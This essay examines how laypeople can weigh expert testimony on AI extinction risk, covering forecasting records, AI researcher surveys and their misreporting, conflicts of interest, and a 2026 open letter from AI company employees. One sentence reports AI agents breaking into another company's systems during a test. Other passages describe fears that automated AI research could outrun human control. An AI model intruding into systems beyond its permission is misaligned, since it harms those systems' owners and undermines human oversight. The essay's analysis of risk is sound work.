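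Critics sometimes accuse scientists of epistemic trespassing, which means passing judgment in a field where they lack competence. Levy makes a related complaint about novices who set out to judge between experts. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, a forum post written after Hinton and Bengio began to warn the public, considers how much weight the three prizewinners deserve. Its author credits them with backing neural networks when most AI researchers preferred symbolic methods, and with persisting through a lean period from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s. But the author suspects that they were partly right for the wrong reason, because they valued the networks' resemblance to the brain, and adds that they did not foresee the speed of recent progress. The author concludes that there are "no real experts in this domain" comparable to the physicists who predicted what an atomic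 bomb could do. On this view, the pioneers deserve more weight than most sources, but any individual's opinion deserves less than it would on most other questions.

The author also reports that Hinton became worried about superintelligence when he realised that backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks, would beat any method modelled on the brain. That judgment is within his own field. A pioneer goes outside that field when predicting what a superintelligent system would do with its abilities, and equally when assuring the public that people would stay in control. Accusing a speaker of trespassing is also odd when no single discipline covers every step of the argument. A layperson can more usefully ask which step the speaker is talking about.

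Doubters have an advantage here because a warner has to defend every step of the argument, while a doubter needs only one to fail. A doubter who thinks current methods will never produce such capable systems can therefore reject the warning using only expertise in machine learning. This advantage shrinks once people speak in probabilities. Suppose a warner gives each of the four steps a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold. The chance that all four hold is then about 13%, which would be a grave danger. A doubter who calls the danger negligible has to be close to certain that at least one step fails, and justifying that takes a lot of expertise.

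### How well have forecasters done on AI?

Forecasters at least have records that anyone can inspect. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They forecast near-term events and disasters later in the century. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes how they did on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known. Four of these were about AI systems' test results, and the table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results.

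| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The results surprised both groups, but surprised the superforecasters more. Each of the four results was two to four times as probable on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters', a likelihood ratio in the experts' favour. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, but that counts much the same evidence four times, because general improvements in language models were behind all four results.

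The experts' readiness to expect progress did not always help them. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. A group that expected every technology to advance quickly would have had the same pattern of success and failure. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than formulas that extended the current trend or assumed no change, partly because many questions concerned slow-moving trends or unlikely events that did not happen.

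Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI. Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel to predict the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. In 2026, the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33% after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

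A reader pointed out that the score of 33% meant five problems out of 15, and that earlier models together had already solved three. The test is small, but a model that solves 14% of such problems in the long run would get five or more out of 15 only about one time in twenty, so luck is a poor explanation for the whole gap. The forecasts also varied widely around the median. A quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030.

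The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that both groups on the panel had raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months. Anderson's responsibility test requires this kind of response to evidence. But forecasters who are repeatedly surprised in the same direction have been slow to learn, because they could have allowed for the pattern in advance.

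The few forecasters who expected fast progress may have been lucky, so believing whatever else they predict can be a mistake. In Huang's simulation, scientists estimate how often a coin lands heads and consult the colleagues with the best records. Early on, some have good records by luck, and their mistakes spread because everyone listens to them. Soon the scientists' opinions are so similar that their records barely differ. For example, if the coin lands heads 70% of the time, forecasts of 70% and 72% have average squared errors of 0.2100 and 0.2104. The group becomes much more accurate when its members wait for 50 tosses before trusting anybody's record. People judging AI forecasters have only a handful of results to go on, and several of those reflect the same advances.

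### From test scores to extinction

So far, the tournament's more accurate short-term forecasters don't hold different views about extinction from the less accurate ones. The correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Knowing who had been most accurate would therefore have told a layperson almost nothing about which side to believe.

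Experts and superforecasters disagreed about the long term. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe, meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 20% and 9%. The gap was widest on AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

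Some of this disagreement may have little to do with AI. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats, as one would expect if people differ in how dangerous they think the world is. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A reader commenting on the announcement noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may not be typical even of those who signed up.

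The wording of the question can greatly change estimates of such small probabilities. Members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the researchers asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought that experts and superforecasters would be less affected, but nobody had tested this.

Records on capabilities do bear on the dispute over how fast AI will improve. Doubters who expected slow improvement have lost some support, and anyone who trusted them for that reason has reason to reconsider. The records don't count against doubters who accept rapid progress but expect people to keep control, because test scores do not measure control. In the tournament, the participants most and least worried about AI largely agreed in their forecasts for 45 shorter-run indicators, and where they agreed, an accurate forecast does not favour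 either side.

The disagreement often persists even when people have the same measurements. In a pilot survey, METR (2025), which tests what AI systems can do, and the institute asked eight experts and ten superforecasters what would follow if AI reached certain levels of ability at AI research. METR says people still disagree significantly about what such measurements imply, with some expecting an economic transformation and others doubting it.

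In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger and asked them to look for cruxes, meaning beliefs that, if changed, would change a person's conclusion. The participants wanted questions that events would answer by 2030. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Waiting ten years would do little to show which group was right. If the concerned group's 20% were spread evenly over the years to 2100, the chance of ten safe years would be about 97%. On the sceptics' estimate, it would be almost 100%. A layperson who began equally confident in both groups should, after ten safe years, be about 51% confident in the sceptics.

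## What do AI experts think about extinction, and how is it misreported?

Since forecasters' records do not show which side is right about extinction, a layperson may ask what AI researchers as a group believe. Surveys can show this if they put neutral questions to a representative sample of the right experts, as Anderson requires. The longest-running surveys on AI come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, it surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, gives the latest results.

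### What AI Impacts asked

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the 2016 survey on the long-run effects of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents gave a probability to each of five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). The median probability for "extremely bad" was 5%, meaning that at least half the respondents gave 5% or more and at least half gave 5% or less.

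AI Impacts later added a more direct question, which has three versions, and each respondent gets one at random. The general version, as its *FAQ* gives it, asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The hundred-year version asks for the probability that this will happen within a hundred years. The loss-of-control version asks for the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI will cause the same outcome.

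*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the 2023 results for the general version, which 1,321 people answered. The Hungarian business site Portfolio gives the 2024 figures in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in the results | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Median, general version | 5% | 10% |
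| Mean, general version | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Share giving at least 10% | 38–51%, depending on the question | 51%, all three versions combined |

A newspaper could truthfully report that the median estimate doubled in about a year, although the mean rose by only about an eighth. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when fairly few of them change their minds.

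The wording of the question also affects the answers. In 2023 the median answer to the loss-of-control version was 10%, twice the median for the general version. But losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so that outcome can't be more probable by this route than by all routes together. Different people answered each version, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but naming a cause seems to have made the outcome feel more likely. Wording affected dates more. Portfolio reports that in 2024 the median researcher gave an even chance of machines outdoing people at every task by 2042, but not of machines being able to do every occupation until 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes a wider gap, of more than 69 years, in an earlier survey.

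People may also type 5% when they mean something far smaller, since the public gave much lower estimates when researchers asked for odds instead of percentages. AI Impacts replies that someone who meant one in a million would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. This is a good answer to the worry about rounding, but asking for a percentage may still make people think of larger numbers.

AI Impacts acknowledges a limitation that matters more for the headlines, which is that "disempowerment" includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their fate, and nobody knows how much of each answer refers to such futures. Some respondents wrote about dangers other than extinction in their comments, and AI Impacts thinks literal extinction may account for only a small part of the probability.

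### Who answered

In 2023 AI Impacts tried to write to everyone who had recently published at six leading AI venues. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 20,066 addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and 2,778 responses. The organisers of the Oregon Petition, by contrast, did not report how many people they asked. AI Impacts paid participants, and its invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk.

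Even so, a response rate of 10% or 15% leaves room for bias if worried people are more likely to answer. Suppose that in 2024 researchers who put the danger at 10% or more were twice as likely to respond as everyone else. They made up 51% of respondents, so they would be about 34% of the people invited. It would then be wrong to say that half of AI researchers hold this view, though a third of the field is still a lot of people.

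AI Impacts has some evidence that the bias is smaller. About 95% of the people who answered anything in 2023 reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. People who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate, 5%, as everyone else. Researchers with a first degree from Asia were less likely to respond and gave higher estimates, so a representative sample might have been slightly more worried. The 2024 sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues.

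Self-selected groups can give very different answers. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard was asked almost the same question as AI Impacts' respondents. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that their median answer before the event was in the 40–60% band. The nonprofit Palisade Research has published interviews with 12 current and former employees of AI laboratories, one of whom puts the chance of extinction at about half. According to the Czech site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade acknowledges that it found them through its own contacts and that they are not a representative sample. The interviews are evidence that some insiders are very worried, but they can't be used to estimate how many.

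It is harder to say whether AI Impacts asked the right experts. Its respondents are on at least the sixth step of Anderson's scale in machine learning, but many are no higher than the fourth on whether AI could cause extinction. In *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an online discussion of the 2023 results, one participant says he doesn't think "expert" was meant to imply any particular expertise in risk. People who had barely considered the subject gave the usual median, which is reassuring about bias but also means that many of the answers were quick guesses.

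In Doran and Zimmerman's climate survey, agreement increased with specialisation. The pattern was weaker in the AI Impacts survey, where respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave risk estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents. Those who had thought a lot about the subject may know more, or they may have done so because it already worried them.

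### Several headlines from the same answers

Suppose ten researchers put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 15%, 25%, 40% and 75%. I have chosen the numbers so that their median is 10% and their mean 18.3%, as in the 2024 survey. All of these headlines would be true:

- Typical AI researcher sees a 10% danger
- AI researchers put the danger at 18% on average
- Most AI researchers see at least a 10% danger
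- Most AI researchers put the danger at 10% or less

The last two can both be true because two of the ten people gave exactly 10%, so six gave at least 10% but only four gave more. If the person who said 75% had not replied, the mean would have fallen to 12% and the median would have stayed at 10%.

In the real survey, 51% of respondents put the chance of disaster at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. A writer can use the second figure to alarm people, by saying that a quarter of researchers see at least a one-in-four chance of disaster, or to calm them, by saying that nearly three quarters put it lower. Time magazine (2024) used a 5% threshold for the 2023 results and correctly reported that a majority gave at least that much.

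AI researchers largely disagree about the size of the risk, so a median of 10% is only the middle of their answers, not a consensus. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that answers to the general version of the question ranged from 0% to 100%. In climate science, by contrast, nearly all the specialists gave the same answer to a yes-or-no question.

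### "Half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction"

VentureBeat reported that roughly half of the respondents to the 2023 survey put the risk above 10%. According to the paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), between 37.8% and 51.4% put it at 10% or more, depending on the question. The top figure must have come from the question about loss of control, because the median answer to every other question was 5%. About a quarter of respondents, fewer than 700 people, answered that question. "Roughly half" is therefore the top of the range, and "above 10%" is wrong because the figure includes people who answered exactly 10%. The researchers made the same mistake in a passage of their study quoted by IFLScience, which says "greater than 10 percent".

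The claim has better support from the 2024 survey. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people, of whom 1,489 answered across the three versions, and 51% of those, or about 760, gave at least 10%. It would be accurate to say that about half of the 1,489 researchers who answered in December 2024 put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more. The short claim is close to this, but it leaves out disempowerment and generalizes from the people who answered to everyone invited. It also presents an old result as current. The answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them, and they predate July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test.

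Some 10% figures don't come from surveys. The summary above the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) says that safety researchers at Anthropic estimate more than a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity "this decade". The article attributes the number to one researcher, Evan Hubinger, who was writing about the next ten years. Another, Jacob Coxon, had said that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but the article quotes no probability from him. The summary seems to have merged the two statements, which a reader can discover by reading a few more paragraphs.

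### "Hardly any serious researcher is worried"

According to AI Impacts, people have often assumed or stated that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. People usually accept this claim without a source because it sounds like common knowledge. Anyone who wanted to support it with a number could now cite a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which, Portfolio reports, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern.

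This appears to be a 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues that AI Impacts compares with its own. AI Impacts says that the O'Donovan survey had a response rate of only 4% and that outsiders cannot see how its organisers chose whom to ask. Those criticisms come from a rival, but the 3% would be misleading even if the sample were perfect, because it measures how many people chose extinction when they could name anything, not how many are worried about it.

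The two surveys are easy to reconcile. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 83% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 46% thought the same of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Many of the 46% are presumably more concerned about something else. A person can consider misinformation the main problem and still put the chance of extinction at 10%, just as most people worry more often about money than about a house fire but still insure their house. It is therefore fair to summarize the 3% as "few AI researchers consider extinction their main concern", but not as "few AI researchers are worried about extinction".

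### Surveys that count other disasters

Some newer surveys ask about events much smaller than extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing other people's. Its 272 experts considered 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. For 18 of these risks, they put the chance of catastrophic harm at 10% or more if current trends continued. The examples of catastrophic harm were more than a million deaths or losses of more than $100 billion, and a single bad hurricane can cause losses that large. Even with practical safeguards, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from inequality and unemployment above 10%, which shows how far the definition is from extinction.

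NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites the study a few lines after Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% chance that AI could kill everyone. The sentence citing the study defines catastrophe, so a careful reader will not be misled, but a hurried one could take both 10% figures as estimates of extinction. The article also presents separate estimates for 18 risks as one chance for AI as a whole.

Cybernews, an online publication, polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian account, reports that 30.4% found it very plausible, and another 33.3% somewhat plausible, that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. "Major risk" is vague, and the question assumes a self-improving system. With so few respondents, the 30.4% could easily be off by nine points in either direction, even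 if the sample were random. Playtech's headline reports that almost 40% of researchers want to slow down the most advanced AI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which apparently describes the same poll, reports that more than half favour slowing or stopping it. Both figures can be right, because Sandle's includes people who want to stop altogether.

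A reader might also ask a chatbot. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the general version of AI Impacts' question. The 10% in its title adds little or no support to the researchers' 2024 median, because such models learn from text that people have written, probably including articles about these surveys. In this they are much like the followers in Goldman's example of the guru.

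### Mistakes and dishonesty

A wrong figure is not by itself evidence of dishonesty. IFLScience called the 5% figure from 2023 the "mean prediction", but it was the median, and the mean was more than three times as high. The article was about researchers who think AI could destroy humanity, so a writer trying to exaggerate would hardly have understated the mean. When AI Impacts announced the 2024 results, it said they came from the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but the announcement page also lists the 2023 survey, which had 1,198 more respondents. This looks like carelessness, because anybody who reads the page can see the error.

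The Forecasting Research Institute made a subtler mistake with its expert panel. It reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the experts had predicted that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to events. The difference is large, because an expert who expected 23 panelists in 100 to choose the rapid scenario could be nearly certain that most of the panel would not call progress rapid.

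A critic who writes as titotal pointed out the problem, and the institute restored the original wording in its report and forum post. This correction counts in the institute's favour under Anderson's responsibility test. The blogger Wladawsky-Berger (2025) gives the 23% as a plain probability, but he may never have seen the correction, so his mistake is weak evidence about his honesty.

A layperson can apply Anderson's honesty test by checking whether a speaker's mistakes all favour the same conclusion and how the speaker responds to correction. A campaigner who has read that the 2024 question included disempowerment and that 1,489 people answered it would be dishonest to keep telling audiences that half of all AI researchers expect extinction. Treating a 10% chance as an expectation would make the claim more dishonest. A sceptic who knows what the 3% measures would be just as dishonest to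 keep presenting it as the share of researchers who worry.

### Acting without a consensus

Anderson tells laypeople to suspend judgment until the experts agree. On a yes-or-no question, that means believing neither answer, but its meaning is less clear when experts have given probabilities from 0% to 100%. Someone who believes neither that AI will cause a catastrophe nor that it will not still has to decide how seriously to take the possibility. Ignoring the danger until there is a consensus means acting as if the most confident doubters were right.

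In principle, a layperson with no reason to trust some respondents more than others would use the mean, because equally credible estimates deserve equal weight. But a few very high answers can raise the mean a lot, and the people who give them may be overconfident. The median is less sensitive to these answers. AI Impacts calls the answers rough estimates and thinks they are often a better reason for urgent research than for acting on the exact numbers.

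Some decisions do not depend on the exact probability of catastrophe. Suppose a country would pay 10,000 units to avoid a certain catastrophe, and proportionately less to make one less likely. A safeguard that cuts the probability by a tenth is then worth 100 units if the probability is 10%. It is worth 1.2 units if the probability is 0.12%, the estimate of the sceptical group in the Forecasting Research Institute's search for cruxes. A voter who can't tell which estimate is better can still support the safeguard if it costs one unit. If it costs 50, it is worth having only if the probability is at least 5%, so the voter has to judge which estimate is better.

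AI Impacts' respondents agreed much more about some policies than about the size of the danger. According to Portfolio, 72% wanted more research on AI safety, although only about half put the danger at 10% or more. They split almost evenly on how fast AI should develop over the next five years, with 34% preferring a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. The choice of pace also depends on a value judgment about how much risk to accept to get AI's benefits sooner.

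## What does a conflict of interest show when both sides have one?

AI researchers disagree too much for surveys to settle whom to believe, so a layperson may look instead at what each speaker stands to gain. Conflicts of interest come first on Anderson's list of reasons to doubt a speaker's honesty. When she searched for "global warming", the third site Google listed rejected the scientific consensus. According to the site, its money came from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that promotes business interests and limited government, so Anderson considered the site doubtful.

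A stake matters because it makes people more likely to assert a claim even if it is false. In *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, Guerrero describes the extreme case, in which a speaker makes a claim only because they are paid to by someone who wants people to believe it whether or not it is true. The speaker would make the claim either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and listeners should not treat the statement as evidence for or against the claim.

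A stake does not prove that a speaker is lying, because people can come to sincerely believe claims that benefit them. Listeners also can't allow for stakes they don't know about. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites a review in which 32% of medical guideline authors had undisclosed financial conflicts.

### How much does funding change conclusions?

Researchers have measured the effect best in medicine, where most reports of clinical trials name the funder. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a systematic review from 2017, combined 75 papers that compared studies sponsored by the makers of drugs and medical devices with other studies. *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) compared documents that give advice and whose writers had financial conflicts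 with similar documents whose writers had none. In the table, a ratio of 1.27 means that the group with a stake favoured the product 1.27 times as often as the group without one. If the interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no effect.

| Type of publication | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsored studies: results on effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 |
| Sponsored studies: overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 |
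| Clinical guidelines | 1.26 | 0.93–1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | 1.20 | 0.99–1.45 |
| Reviews of the literature | 1.20 | 0.97–1.49 |
| Opinion pieces | 2.62 | 0.91–7.55 |

Sloppy methods do not seem to explain the gap, since the sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard checks of quality, and better on blinding (keeping patients or staff from knowing who receives the treatment). But their conclusions matched their results less often. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) mentions other ways for sponsors to influence a study, including the choice of question and selective reporting. A company could, for example, run a well-run trial that compares its drug with a weak rival.

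Part of the gap may have innocent causes, as with the cancer-drug reports that Goldman cited. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, a review of infant formula trials, found no significant link between funding and conclusions. But 80% of its 40 industry trials reached positive conclusions, compared with 64% of its 11 independent trials. The ratio, about 1.26, is close to Cochrane's, so the review probably included too few independent trials to detect the effect.

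An effect of this size should reduce a reader's trust but not eliminate it. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all new drugs work. Independent studies endorse 80% of the drugs that work and 30% of those that don't, while the makers' studies endorse 90% and 57%. The makers' studies then reach favourable conclusions about a third more often than the independent ones, the same ratio as in Cochrane's review. A reader should be 73% confident that a drug works after an independent endorsement and 61% confident after the maker's.

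### Whose pressures are worse?

The test is easiest to use when only one side has a stake. Guerrero objects that almost all experts have a stake if interests include fame, power and the wish to have one's views widely known. People then learn little from a disclosure, just as they learn little from hearing that a mechanic earns money from repairs.

Levy applies a similar argument to climate science in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*. Many scientists live partly on "soft money", meaning salaries that depend on winning the next grant, and they also want prestige. Defenders of mainstream science often reply that anyone who overturned the consensus would be richly rewarded. Levy answers that gathering strong evidence against such a broad theory would take years and the help of many laboratories, which a dissenter would struggle to get. He thinks that novices who really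 don't know whom to trust lack the knowledge to compare the two sides' pressures, though he does not claim that climate scientists are as compromised as industry-funded sceptics.

The medical reviews partly answer this objection. The researchers on the independent studies presumably wanted grants and fame too, but the sponsored studies were still more favourable. Money from someone who wants a particular answer therefore seems to add bias beyond the ordinary pressures of a career. Laypeople can often recognise such money by asking what would happen to a speaker's income if they said the opposite. A think tank that changed its position on global warming could lose its donors, while a tenured climatologist who did so would keep their salary.

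However, the reviews compare researchers within medicine, so they cannot detect a bias shared by a whole field, which was Goldman's worry. They also offer little evidence on interests other than money. Nejstgaard and colleagues found one relevant study, which covered 12 guidelines on breast cancer screening. Guidelines with radiologists among their authors were 2.1 times as likely to recommend routine screening, but the confidence interval ran from 0.92 to 4.77, which includes no difference. Levy's objection is therefore hardest to answer when both sides have money at stake, or when one side's interest is financial and the other's is not. Both situations occur in the dispute over AI.

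Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines* advises readers to rely mainly on authors without financial conflicts. Following this advice in the AI dispute would exclude many of the people who know the most advanced systems best.

### Who gains from which view of AI?

Many employees of AI companies own shares in them. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI's Economic Reckoning*, writes that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic will soon be worth tens of millions or even billions of dollars. Employees who own shares gain if customers think the products are powerful and safe, and lose if governments restrict sales. That gives them a reason to play down the danger.

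Critics of the companies suspect the opposite motive. A company that warns that its product could overpower humanity is also advertising how capable the product is, and strict rules might keep out smaller rivals. But this kind of publicity can also harm the company. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its models after officials judged that it had similar capabilities.

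Sometimes a company has both safety and commercial reasons to support a policy. Willison (2026) describes a statement in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological attacks and called for a crackdown on large-scale "distillation", the practice of training one model on another's answers. A crackdown might make misuse harder, but it would also protect Anthropic's sales. Nobody can tell from the request alone which reason mattered more.

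Outside the companies, much of the money for safety research comes from philanthropists who already worry about AI, notably Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. A researcher who decided that the danger was negligible might lose this funding. Some of the companies' newly rich employees are also looking for causes to support, so profits from AI may pay for more of this research in future.

Investors in AI have a reason to resist rules that would slow it down. In 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political fund that has opposed candidates who favour strict AI laws. Companies that sell chips or give away their models also have money at stake in how governments judge the danger.

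Academics who have spent years predicting an AI catastrophe, or ridiculing the idea, would find it embarrassing to change their minds, and this could make them resist evidence that they are wrong. *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines* quotes a report on medical researchers who had staked their careers on a theory and would probably resist learning that it had no basis. Both sides of the AI dispute also have financial interests. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit that relies on donors who want safer AI. LeCun founded a company based on an alternative to today's language models, so he gains if investors believe those models are a dead end.

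People often choose jobs that suit what they already believe, in which case the belief led to the conflict of interest. A layperson can check which came first. Bengio was warning the public two years before he founded LawZero, and LeCun criticised language models before he had a rival company to promote. But LeCun was already working for Meta, which had its own reasons to oppose regulation, when he dismissed the danger of extinction.

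### Speaking against one's interest

A statement against the speaker's interest can be stronger evidence than the same statement from someone neutral. In the drug example, the makers' studies fail to endorse 10% of the drugs that work and 43% of those that don't. A reader who starts at even odds should be 19% confident that a drug works after its maker's study fails to endorse it, and 22% confident if the study was independent. The difference is small because the makers' bias in the example is moderate. It grows when a speaker would lose a lot by making the statement, and so would need a strong reason to make it.

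On July 28, 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signers that day, all from companies that build the most advanced models. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signers warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow AI development.

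The letter is weaker testimony against interest than it looks, because although many of the signers profit from rapid progress, it did not ask any company to slow down yet. Nolan quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers and said "they don't want a pause". The blogger thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter by the next day, so the employees who signed were hardly defying their employers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also said that the world might have to pace AI development.

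Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each might prefer that everyone slow down rather than race, but a company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals. A company therefore loses much less by asking for a rule that binds everybody than by stopping on its own. A leading company might even welcome such a rule without believing in the danger, because the rule would make it harder for rivals to catch up.

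The careful wording also made the letter easier to sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superhuman AI would probably cause human extinction, complained that readers could take "emerging risks" to mean recent security breaches while signers meant the end of humanity. thezvi agrees that the phrase is ambiguous but defends it as necessary to get so many signatures. The letter is good evidence that the signers want the option to slow down, but it can't show how many of them expect a catastrophe.

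The signers were also a small minority of staff, at 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind, according to a count thezvi quotes that uses LinkedIn's staff numbers. As with the Oregon Petition, people who didn't sign may have disagreed, not cared or never seen the letter. But unlike most of that petition's signers, these signers work in the industry they were writing about.

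Some of them took a greater risk in their own statements. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently want an international slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". Discussing a ban on one's employer's main business takes more courage than signing a letter the employer endorses. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes a direct challenge to employers, in which nearly a thousand people urged the two companies to resist military demands while both were reportedly negotiating a deal. Signing that letter was probably riskier, but the letter concerned surveillance and weapons, so it is not evidence about losing control of AI.

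### What a resignation can show

Daniel Kokotajlo expected to lose far more. He left OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to act responsibly as its systems approached human abilities, and he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He believed that refusing would cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. After journalists reported on these agreements the following month, OpenAI said it would not take back former employees' shares, and he kept his.

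His refusal is still strong evidence of sincerity, because he expected to lose the money when he refused. It is weaker evidence that he was right about the danger, since colleagues with access to similar information stayed. He later co-wrote "AI 2027", a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, and now leads an AI forecasting nonprofit. His later warnings therefore help his career, and listeners should not give them the extra weight that his resignation earned.

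Doubts can go against a speaker's interest too. In 2022 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, whose field depends heavily on worried donors, published a long list of weaknesses in the usual argument that AI will cause a catastrophe. Safety researchers tend to admire this kind of self-criticism, so it may have done her little harm. It would be more revealing if a safety researcher decided that the danger was small and gave up a grant. The public probably wouldn't hear about it, because a researcher who quietly changes subject attracts less attention than one who resigns with a warning about extinction.

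## When is withholding data or methods a bad sign?

Anderson counts "refusing to share data for no good reason" as a sign that a scientist is evading accountability. A layperson can notice a refusal without understanding the data, but judging whether the reason is good takes more work. In the AI case, someone who resigns from a company with a warning and an executive who says the tests went well may both have seen test results that nobody outside the company can look at.

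### Why a refusal counts against a source

The sociologist Robert Merton described norms that scientists expect each other to follow, and MacCoun (1998) thinks non-scientists widely share them. Under these norms, scientists should make their information public and scrutinise new findings strictly, for example by repeating the work. Secrecy about data makes that scrutiny very hard. In *Transparency in Public Science*, Jasanoff (2006) calls openness almost an article of faith in technologically advanced democracies.

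Laypeople benefit from shared data even if they never look at it. If hostile experts have had a researcher's data for ten years and found only small mistakes, the work is probably sound. The absence of known mistakes means very little if no outsider has ever had the data.

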